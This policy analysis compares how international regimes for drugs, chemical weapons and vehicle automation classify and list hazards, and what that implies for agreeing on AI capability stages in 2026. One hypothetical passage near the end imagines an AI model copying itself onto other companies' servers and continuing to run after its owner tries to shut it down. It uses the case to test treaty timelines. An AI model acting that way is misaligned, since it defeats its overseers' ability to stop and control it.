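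GCSP sees signs that the two governments could agree on extreme risks. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol would need some definition of "most advanced", but not a shared view of when AI becomes superintelligence. It would also protect both governments without restricting what either could build for itself.

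### Where governments stand in late 2026

Finland and Norway have come closest to proposing stages. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China. By late October, 29 countries supported the call.

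A meeting is a sensible first response to a crossed threshold because a false alarm would do little damage. However, the call does not define any thresholds or specify who would detect that a model had crossed one. Its proposed mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, would be one way to detect this.

The United States opposes new institutions of this kind. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Stan notes that the United States was not offering its own rules as an alternative. Canada signalled that it would push for more attention to safety. The G20 cannot bind its members, but governments often cite its agreed wording at home.

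American companies have been more open to cooperation than their government. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for common standards for testing models. The Hindustan Times article *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) says that safer AI is technically feasible and that the obstacles are the quarrels between American laboratories and Washington, and between the United States and China.

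The US government talks to China directly through a dialogue that the two countries set up in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that they planned a further exchange for November. President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington that AI should always be under human control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". According to the White House, the two countries also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

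China is meanwhile building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is mainly to help countries cooperate on innovation. If it and a Western-backed institution both began setting standards for advanced AI, they could place the same model at different stages.

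The UN has the widest membership but little power over AI. All 193 member states could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments gave top priority to getting help with building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Many poorer countries may therefore want access to AI in return for accepting limits on it. The UN's scientific panel could become a source of neutral evidence about capabilities, but its leaders have avoided recommending policies. The dialogue's current mandate includes only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

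Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the United States. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) recommends that Britain use the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but thinks both the United States and China would have to support them.

### The case against agreeing on stages

Governments could set separate limits for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. This would answer much of the objection that AI models' abilities are too uneven to fit on a single scale of stages, but each limit would need its own definition and tests.

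Developers might also train models to fall just below a published threshold, as companies do with other regulatory limits, and the public might assume that anything below it was safe. Between rival countries, announcing what stage a developer has reached could be more dangerous than publishing a threshold. If an international body announced that an American company was one step from superintelligence, China would know it had limited time to act. But a government that is told nothing may imagine something worse, so it is hard to say whether the announcement would make an attack more likely.

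Limits could also protect whoever is already ahead. Under the draft agreement, existing American and Chinese models could stay in use while other countries could not train equivalents. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes the warnings about AI seriously but cautions against using them as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Scher and colleagues propose offering members access to chips and to permitted uses of AI. This might satisfy countries that mainly want to use the technology, but it would do less for France or India, which want to develop their own.

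Negotiations might also take too long. Governments took 13 years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and it still imposes no duties. Diplomats could achieve more by setting aside the question of what superintelligence is and working on tests, incident reports and emergency contacts, which don't depend on the answer. This seems right for the next year or two, but it is less convincing if some future model is too dangerous to build at all, because governments would need to have agreed beforehand where to stop.

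Some people who want much stricter rules don't want to wait for an agreement either. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls on every country to license AI developers immediately and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. A large economy such as the EU could do this without anyone else's consent, but it could not stop an excluded company from training a dangerous model in another country and using it there.

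## Agreed lists and levels for drugs, chemicals and vehicles

Governments have agreed on legal classes for drugs, toxic chemicals and vehicles, and have revised them for years. They still argue about individual cases, but each field has settled rules on who supplies the evidence, who votes and what a country can do if it loses. These procedures would be slow for AI. A routine decision on a new drug takes about seven months, and the first change to the lists in the chemical weapons treaty took almost twenty months.

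### How a drug gets onto a list

Two treaties control most drugs. The 1961 treaty mainly covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, while the 1971 treaty covers substances such as amphetamines and LSD. Each has four lists, called schedules, with different controls. In the 1971 treaty, Schedule I is the strictest and Schedule IV the lightest, but in the 1961 treaty, Schedule IV is for drugs already in Schedule I that seem especially harmful and have little medical use.

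A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change to the international lists of controlled drugs, according to *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. A WHO committee of independent experts reviews how addictive and harmful the substance is and whether doctors need it. The 53 governments on the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote on the proposal.

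The scientists have more power under the 1961 treaty, because the Commission can only accept or reject what WHO recommends. The Commission decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, and the change applies to each country as soon as that country receives notice. Under the 1971 treaty, the Commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it can also consider economic or social factors and choose a different schedule or none. A decision needs 36 votes, two-thirds of all members, and takes effect after 180 days. Under either treaty, a country that dislikes the result can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it.

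The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) also lets governments partially opt out. Within the 180 days, a government can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed substance, but it must still apply a minimum set.

Compliance depends heavily on record-keeping. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961), governments send estimates of their needs and statistics on their use to a board of 13 experts. If a country makes and imports 1,100 kg of a drug when its limit is 1,000 kg, the board deducts the extra 100 kg from the next year's limit. It can also recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with a country that seriously breaks the rules. This system works fairly well for pharmaceutical companies, which keep records, but not for smugglers, who don't report what they trade.

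### Cannabis and coca

WHO began its review of cannabis on 2 December 2016 (Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, 2022, *WHO’s first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis*). In 2019 it recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but keeping it in Schedule I. The Commission postponed its vote from March to December 2020 to clarify the consequences (Commission decision, 2020, *Changes in the scope of control of substances*).

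The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted exactly four years after the review began. The change passed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, according to the Commission's *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020). The United States, India and most of the EU members on the Commission voted for it, while China, Russia and Japan voted against. If one supporter had switched sides, the change would have failed. Under the 1971 treaty's rules, the change would have fallen nine votes short.

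Because cannabis stayed in Schedule I, the treaty still limits it to medical and scientific purposes. Canada and Uruguay had already legalised it for recreational use. The board of experts has criticised both countries, but other countries have not cut off their trade in medicines. Agreeing on a class therefore doesn't guarantee that every country will follow its rules, although this disagreement has caused little trouble between governments.

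The 1961 treaty required countries to end the chewing of coca leaf, a traditional practice in the Andes, within 25 years. After the United States and others blocked an amendment, Bolivia withdrew from the treaty in June 2011 and applied to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that it would not accept part of the treaty. The reservation allows coca chewing, coca tea and enough cultivation to supply them (United Nations, 2013).

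Other members could have kept Bolivia out. A reservation stands unless a third of the parties object within twelve months, under the rule quoted in United Nations (2012). That meant 61 of the 183 parties, and only 15 objected, according to UNODC's *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention*. Bolivia's return took effect on 10 February 2013 (Youngers, *Bolivia Officially Returns as a Party to the 1961 Single Convention*). It now accepts the treaty's other controls, which is probably better for everyone than a permanent exit. A country would struggle to leave and rejoin in this way under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement, because it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters before leaving.

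Bolivia and Colombia later asked for a scientific review of coca. WHO's experts agreed that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea does not appear to pose a serious risk to public health. They still recommended keeping coca in Schedule I because it is easy and profitable to turn into cocaine. WHO (2026) reports that the Commission did not have to vote on the recommendation in March 2026 because it proposed no change.

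Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, object that the treaty's rule on "convertible" substances was meant for chemicals that react to form a drug, whereas coca leaf already contains cocaine. They calculate that a smuggler would need about 700,000 tea bags, costing almost $90,000, to extract a kilogram of cocaine. That is a good answer to fears about exported tea, but not about bulk leaf, for which they rely on the treaty's separate controls on cultivation. Those controls would remain in force.

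Their complaint about the experts is more relevant to AI. WHO excluded anyone from the Andean region or with expertise on coca, in case they had preconceived opinions. If governments could vote on an AI capability only after a recommendation from scientists, they would argue over the choice of scientists too. It would be hard to find people who understand the most advanced models and have never worked for, or publicly criticised, the companies that build them.

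### A chemical ban that is wider than its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard gas, is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics.

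The ban applies whether or not a chemical is on these lists. The OPCW, which runs the treaty, publishes the treaty's definition, under which any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists because waterworks all over the world need it, but a bomb filled with chlorine is still a chemical weapon.

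Under the schedules, members report their production of listed chemicals above certain amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit the plants. The treaty also has verification measures for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals (National Authority CWC, India, *Fundamental Provisions*). These measures matter because a plant that makes pesticides might be able to switch to nerve agents.

The lists did not change until after March 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was a Novichok, one of a group that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed decades earlier. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, but member countries did not have to declare small amounts made for research because the group was not in Schedule 1.

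Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a change to the lists goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes it, and the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the Council supports the change, members have another 90 days to object, and it passes if none does.
4. If anyone objects, the next conference of all the members decides.
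5. The change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval, unless they agree on a different date.

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes how this worked in practice. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made their proposal on 16 October 2018, and the Council approved it 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia distanced itself from the decision but did not block it. It then objected on 9 April, a few days before the proposal would have passed automatically.

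Russia also proposed five groups of chemicals for Schedule 1. The Council rejected the proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one group did not meet the criteria. Burundi objected, so both proposals went to the conference in November 2019. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the members adopted everything else by consensus. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

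Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation". Governments agreed on which chemicals to list even though they could not agree on who had poisoned the Skripals. It probably helped that Russia got some of its own entries onto the list and that the new text did not blame anyone for the attack.

They had also disagreed about how broadly to write the entries. The Western proposal described two families of molecules in general terms that covered about 300 billion possible structures. Russia's entries for the same families covered seven. A broad description includes variants that nobody has made yet, but Russia pointed out that it can also include some that are not very poisonous. The final list includes the two broad families and some narrower entries.

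Even this was not broad enough. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fitted neither. The agent was still a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion. Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia, which did not answer them properly, Kelle reports. They could have requested a challenge inspection, but no member has ever done so.

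An AI treaty could copy this combination of a general ban and a list. For example, it could ban the use of any AI system to attack hospitals or power grids, and keep a list of capabilities only to decide which models need testing. An out-of-date list would then weaken the testing but not the ban. But a rule about purpose depends on what people intend, and nobody appears to have intended the Medicare breach. Such a rule would therefore work better against deliberate misuse than against accidents.

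### Six levels of driving automation

The nearest thing to agreed stages of machine autonomy is J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** a person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either the steering or the speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, but the driver must watch the road all the time.
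- **Level 3:** the system drives in certain conditions, and the person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system drives in certain conditions and can stop safely without help.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive anywhere a person could.

The levels describe how the person and the machine divide the driving, not how well the machine drives. A slow shuttle that can only go round an airport car park can be Level 4, while a car that crosses a busy city under a driver's supervision is Level 2. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the system, and there is no test.

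Many governments have borrowed the scale. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, switched from its own scale to SAE's in 2016. China's national standard of 2021 also has levels from 0 to 5, with minor differences. Germany and Japan first allowed Level 3 cars and later allowed driverless ones in approved areas, though their laws describe the functions in different words from SAE's. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the levels. Its test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it.

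When duties depend on a system's level, companies have a reason to choose carefully which level they claim. California requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 and above. Tesla told the state's regulators that the city-streets feature of its "Full Self-Driving" system was Level 2, because a driver had to supervise it, and so did not need a permit. This was a reasonable reading of the standard, but the product's name suggested much more advanced automation.

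Google DeepMind researchers hoped that the scale in their paper *Levels of AGI* would be as useful as SAE's scale for driving automation. But the line between SAE's Levels 2 and 3 is fairly clear because it concerns one task, driving, and depends on whether a person has to watch the road. The AGI levels are not tied to a single task. The paper's separate scale for autonomy is closer to SAE's and might be easier to put into law.

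### Approving a vehicle once

Europe and Japan check vehicles before they go on sale, under a system called type approval. Under a 1958 UN agreement, governments that apply the same regulation must accept each other's approvals under it. A headlamp approved in Germany can therefore be sold in Japan without another test.

Neither the United States nor China has joined this agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA buys some to test afterwards and can order recalls. A German approval therefore has no legal force in the United States, and an American company's own certificate is not enough in Germany. Carmakers have long paid for two sets of tests, and sometimes two designs, but the difference in rules has mostly remained a business cost and an occasional subject of trade talks.

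A second agreement, from 1998, includes the United States, China, the EU and Japan. Its members adopt common technical rules by consensus, but each puts them into its own law and enforces them in its own way. They do not have to accept each other's certificates.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It passed two versions, one for each of two agreements, and the version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). On the usual timetable, the regulation would take effect around January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of receiving notice.

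The 1998 version covers systems that can perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what manufacturers must do:

- run a safety management system
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- set out the evidence that the system is safe
- keep monitoring it after sale

The forum also had to adapt its older rules, many of which assume that a car has a driver. By June 2026 its experts had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

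UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to prevent "fragmented national approaches". Some fragmentation will probably remain, because GlobalAutoRegs' record of the preparatory meetings mentions a national regulation that follows the draft global text but adds more detailed provisions.

The United States and the EU could use the two agreements as a model for a practical compromise on AI. They could adopt the same tests for frontier models, with American companies certifying their own results and European officials checking them before release. Companies could then prepare one set of evidence, even if neither government accepted the other's decision.

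### The procedures compared

| | Drugs, 1961 | Drugs, 1971 | Chemical weapons | Vehicles, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A party or WHO | A party or WHO | A party | Usually a working group of the parties' experts |
| Who decides | The Commission, only on WHO's recommendation | The Commission, after WHO's assessment | The Executive Council, or all members if one objects | The parties |
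| Majority | More than half of votes cast | Two-thirds of members | No objections, or at the conference consensus if possible and otherwise two-thirds | Four-fifths of votes cast |
| Time for a change | About 7 months, but 4 years for cannabis | About 13 months | About 12 months, but 20 for Novichoks | About 6 months after the vote, and often years of drafting before it |
| Opt-out | Only by a reservation on joining | Partial, by notice within 180 days | None | Yes, each party chooses which regulations to apply |
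| Checks | Estimates and statistics | National inspections and statistics | Declarations and international inspections | Tests before sale and checks on factories |

The vehicle agreement requires the largest majority but lets countries opt out of individual regulations, so a government that loses a vote has little reason to undermine the system. The chemical treaty allows no exceptions, but in return any single member can send a proposal to the full conference. An AI treaty binding every country would probably need a similar safeguard, which would slow it down.

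### A new AI capability on the same timetable

Suppose countries have a treaty that lists restricted AI capabilities. On 1 January 2027 a government reports that a new model can copy itself onto other companies' servers and keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. This capability is not on the list, so somebody proposes adding it.

The most recent drug decisions show how long an uncontroversial case realistically takes. WHO announced its review of three new substances on 18 August 2025, according to UNODC's *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (2025). The experts met in October, and the Commission's vote was set for 10 March 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the previous day's meeting. That is 204 days from announcement to vote, and the 1971 treaty adds another 180 before a decision takes effect. For chemicals, the minimum is about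 360 days if everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody objects, while the Novichok change took 600.

AI developers release new models much more often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and followed it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The table assumes that a leading developer releases a new model every three months.

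| Procedure | Days | Controls begin | New models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug treaty, routine case | 204 | 24 July 2027 | 2 |
| Chemical treaty, no objection | 360 | 27 December 2027 | 3 |
| 1971 drug treaty, routine case | 384 | 20 January 2028 | 4 |
| Chemical treaty, at the Novichok pace | 600 | 23 August 2028 | 6 |
| 1961 drug treaty, at the cannabis pace | 1,461 | 1 January 2031 | 16 |

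The delay would matter less if the new entry described a capability rather than a particular model, because it would also cover every later model with that capability. But during those months developers could lawfully sell such models or publish their weights. Nobody could recall published weights, whereas police can still seize what is left of a drug that is listed late.

The table also leaves out the time before anyone makes a proposal. More than seven months passed between the Salisbury attack and the proposal to list Novichoks, even though the victims were in hospital and laboratories could analyse samples. The delay could be longer for AI, because a developer might discover a dangerous capability in private and tell nobody.

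Drug control has a partial solution to delays in assessing new substances. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can order countries to apply the treaty's Schedule I controls to a substance while WHO is still assessing it, according to UNODC. An AI treaty could allow similar temporary limits. The draft AI agreement, for example, would let an official change a threshold for 30 days.

Very fast controls have drawbacks too. The 180-day wait is partly meant to let governments write rules and companies prepare. The American order on Fable 5 gave Anthropic no time to prepare, so everyone lost access. Temporary limits would work better if developers had to prepare for them, for example by building a way to disable one capability without withdrawing the whole model.
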